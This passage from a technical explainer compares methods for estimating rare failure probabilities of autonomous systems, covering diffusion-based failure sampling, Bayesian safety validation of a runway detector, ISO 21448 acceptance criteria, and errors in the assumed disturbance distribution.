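For the south road, random sampling took 707 million runs to find 1,028 failures, and a diffusion sample is about 147,000 times as likely to fail as a random run. For the north road, it is only six times as likely to fail, after 90 hours of training. For the west road, a coverage of 0.43 means that the model misses much of the variety in the true failures, so the mix of failures it generates could be misleading.

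Wang and colleagues took their failure probabilities from the random runs because their diffusion model generates failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur. To use the model for importance sampling, a tester would also need the density $q(\mathbf{x})$ of each generated sample.

### Fitting a model of where the system fails

If a run depends on only a few inputs, a tester can learn the failure region directly. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical stand-in for the simulator. Theirs is a Gaussian process, which predicts how likely each input is to cause a failure and how uncertain that prediction is. In every round, three rules each choose one new input to simulate:

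- an input where the surrogate is uncertain, with a preference for likely inputs;
- an input close to the predicted boundary between safe and failing inputs, again with a preference for likely ones;
- an input drawn from the predicted failure region in proportion to its nominal density.

The preference for likely inputs fades in the first two rules as the rounds go on, so that the search eventually covers everything. At the end, the method returns all the failures it simulated, the one with the highest density, and an estimate of the failure probability. For two inputs, it gets the probability from a grid of 500 × 500 points:

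$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\hat{y}(\mathbf{x}_i)}{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)} ,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 otherwise. These 250,000 predictions need no further simulation.

On three artificial problems with known failure probabilities, the estimates after 999 simulations were within 1% of the true values. The same surrogate fitted to uniformly chosen inputs was off by 26%, 17% and 5%. In a test with 90 simulations, the error was 3.6% with all three rules and 4.4% with the exploration rule alone. The boundary rule alone gave an error of 94%, because without exploration it can concentrate on one failure region and miss another.

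Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing approach. They varied the glide slope and the distance to the runway, and counted a missed runway as a failure. Of 999 simulated images, 571 were failures, and the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. The accuracy of this estimate is unknown because the true probability is unknown. Random sampling would have produced about six failures in as many images, and would need about 17,000 images to reach a 10% error. The reduction in the number of images is therefore useful, but much smaller than for very rare failures. The developers use the work to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

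This approach is impractical for a crosswalk trajectory with hundreds of components. A grid with 500 values per input would have about $1.6\times10^{16}$ points for just six inputs, and the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of simulations. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for higher dimensions. A tester can also describe each scenario with a few parameters, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting position, but then the result doesn't cover failures that require a particular sequence of disturbances.

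### What each method costs

| Method | Simulator runs | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | None after the search | A mean and covariance matrix, and a Gaussian to justify the ranking | An order for the failures found |
| Plain random sampling | About $100/P_{\text{fail}}$ for a 10% error | Samples from the nominal distribution | Failure probability with an error estimate |
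| Failure resampling | 450 in the one-dimensional example, 10 million for the runway | A failure from every important mode, and nominal densities | Failure probability, often too low |
| Hamiltonian sampling | 20,000 samples at the crosswalk, each taking several gradient calculations | Gradients through the simulator and the system | Varied failures, and their relative frequency if the chains mix |
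| Diffusion model | 50,000 to 100,000 in the 2024 tests | A measure of closeness to failure | Varied failures, but no probability |
| Bayesian safety validation | 999 for the runway detector | A handful of inputs | Failures, the most likely one found, and a probability |

The run counts come from different problems, so they give a sense of scale but can't be used to rank the methods. Rescoring with the distance takes by far the least computation, and a tester with thousands of failures can reasonably use it to decide which ones to resample first. For a moderately common failure, plain random sampling should come next, because it has the fewest ways to go wrong.

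### From a probability to a rate of harm

In *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) argue that engineers should certify robots by their probability of failure, because a real robot will probably fail at some point. Car makers also need to convert this probability into a rate, since their safety targets are set per kilometre or per hour.

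ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when a driving function works as built but misjudges a situation. As Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain, it asks the developer to set an acceptance criterion, $A_H$, the highest tolerable rate of a given harm. In the standard's example, an automatic emergency brake must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If such events occur at random at a constant rate, the distance the developer has to drive without a single one is

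$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{A_H} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. Suppose the tolerable rate is one event per million kilometres and $\alpha$ is 5%. The test fleet has to drive 3 million kilometres without one unjustified braking. If one occurs, the test has failed, and the developer can't rescue it by driving further.

Most unjustified brakings hurt nobody, so the standard allows a correction. Suppose another car follows dangerously close in 10% of cases, its driver can't avoid a collision in 20% of those, and half of the collisions are severe enough to count. Then only 1% of unjustified brakings cause the harm in question, so the tolerable rate of unjustified braking is 100 times higher and the test distance falls to 30,000 kilometres.

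The same arithmetic works with a simulated failure probability. The rate of a dangerous behaviour is the rate of its triggering situation multiplied by the probability of the behaviour in that situation. If a car meets a crosswalk scene like the simulated one every 10 kilometres and hits the pedestrian with a probability of $3.17\times10^{-5}$ each time, it averages one collision per 316,000 kilometres. A Mahalanobis distance of 4 can't replace that probability in the calculation.

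The calculation also needs a defensible estimate of how often the scene occurs, with its own uncertainty. If two estimates each hold with 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence. Betschinske and colleagues judge that no method they reviewed can fully replace road testing. They rate driving in simulation as easy to quantify but not ready for use, and they describe their ratings as subjective.

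### Errors in the nominal distribution

All of these probabilities are calculated under the nominal distribution, and running more simulations doesn't reduce the errors that come from getting that distribution wrong. The probabilities are also more sensitive to its scale than the ranking by distance is. If every standard deviation is really 10% larger than the tester assumed, the order of the distances doesn't change, but the chance of exceeding the threshold of 4 becomes 4.4 times as large, and the chance of missing the runway becomes about 100 times as large. If the disturbance has the same standard deviation but follows the heavy-tailed t distribution used earlier, the chance of exceeding 4 is 0.31%, or 97 times the Gaussian value.

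The intersection study shows how far a test distribution can be from real use. Wang and colleagues chose the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of failures. Taken literally, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.6 units of length in a scene where a lane is 0.04 units wide. Their failure rates are a sound basis for comparing samplers, but they don't describe any real car. Moss and colleagues say the exact failure probability in their runway study depends largely on the assumed distribution of approaches, and they recommend learning that distribution from flight data.

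Importance sampling lets a tester try a different disturbance distribution $p$ without running new simulations. The simulator's response to a disturbance doesn't depend on how likely the disturbance is, so the tester only has to recompute the weights of the recorded runs. In the one-dimensional example, the same 450 runs centred at 4 also give the probability for a standard deviation of 1.1, with an error of about 9%. This works as long as the recorded runs cover the failures that contribute most to the probability under the new distribution. If sensor errors turn out to persist and the original runs contain only brief ones, the tester has to search for failures and sample again.
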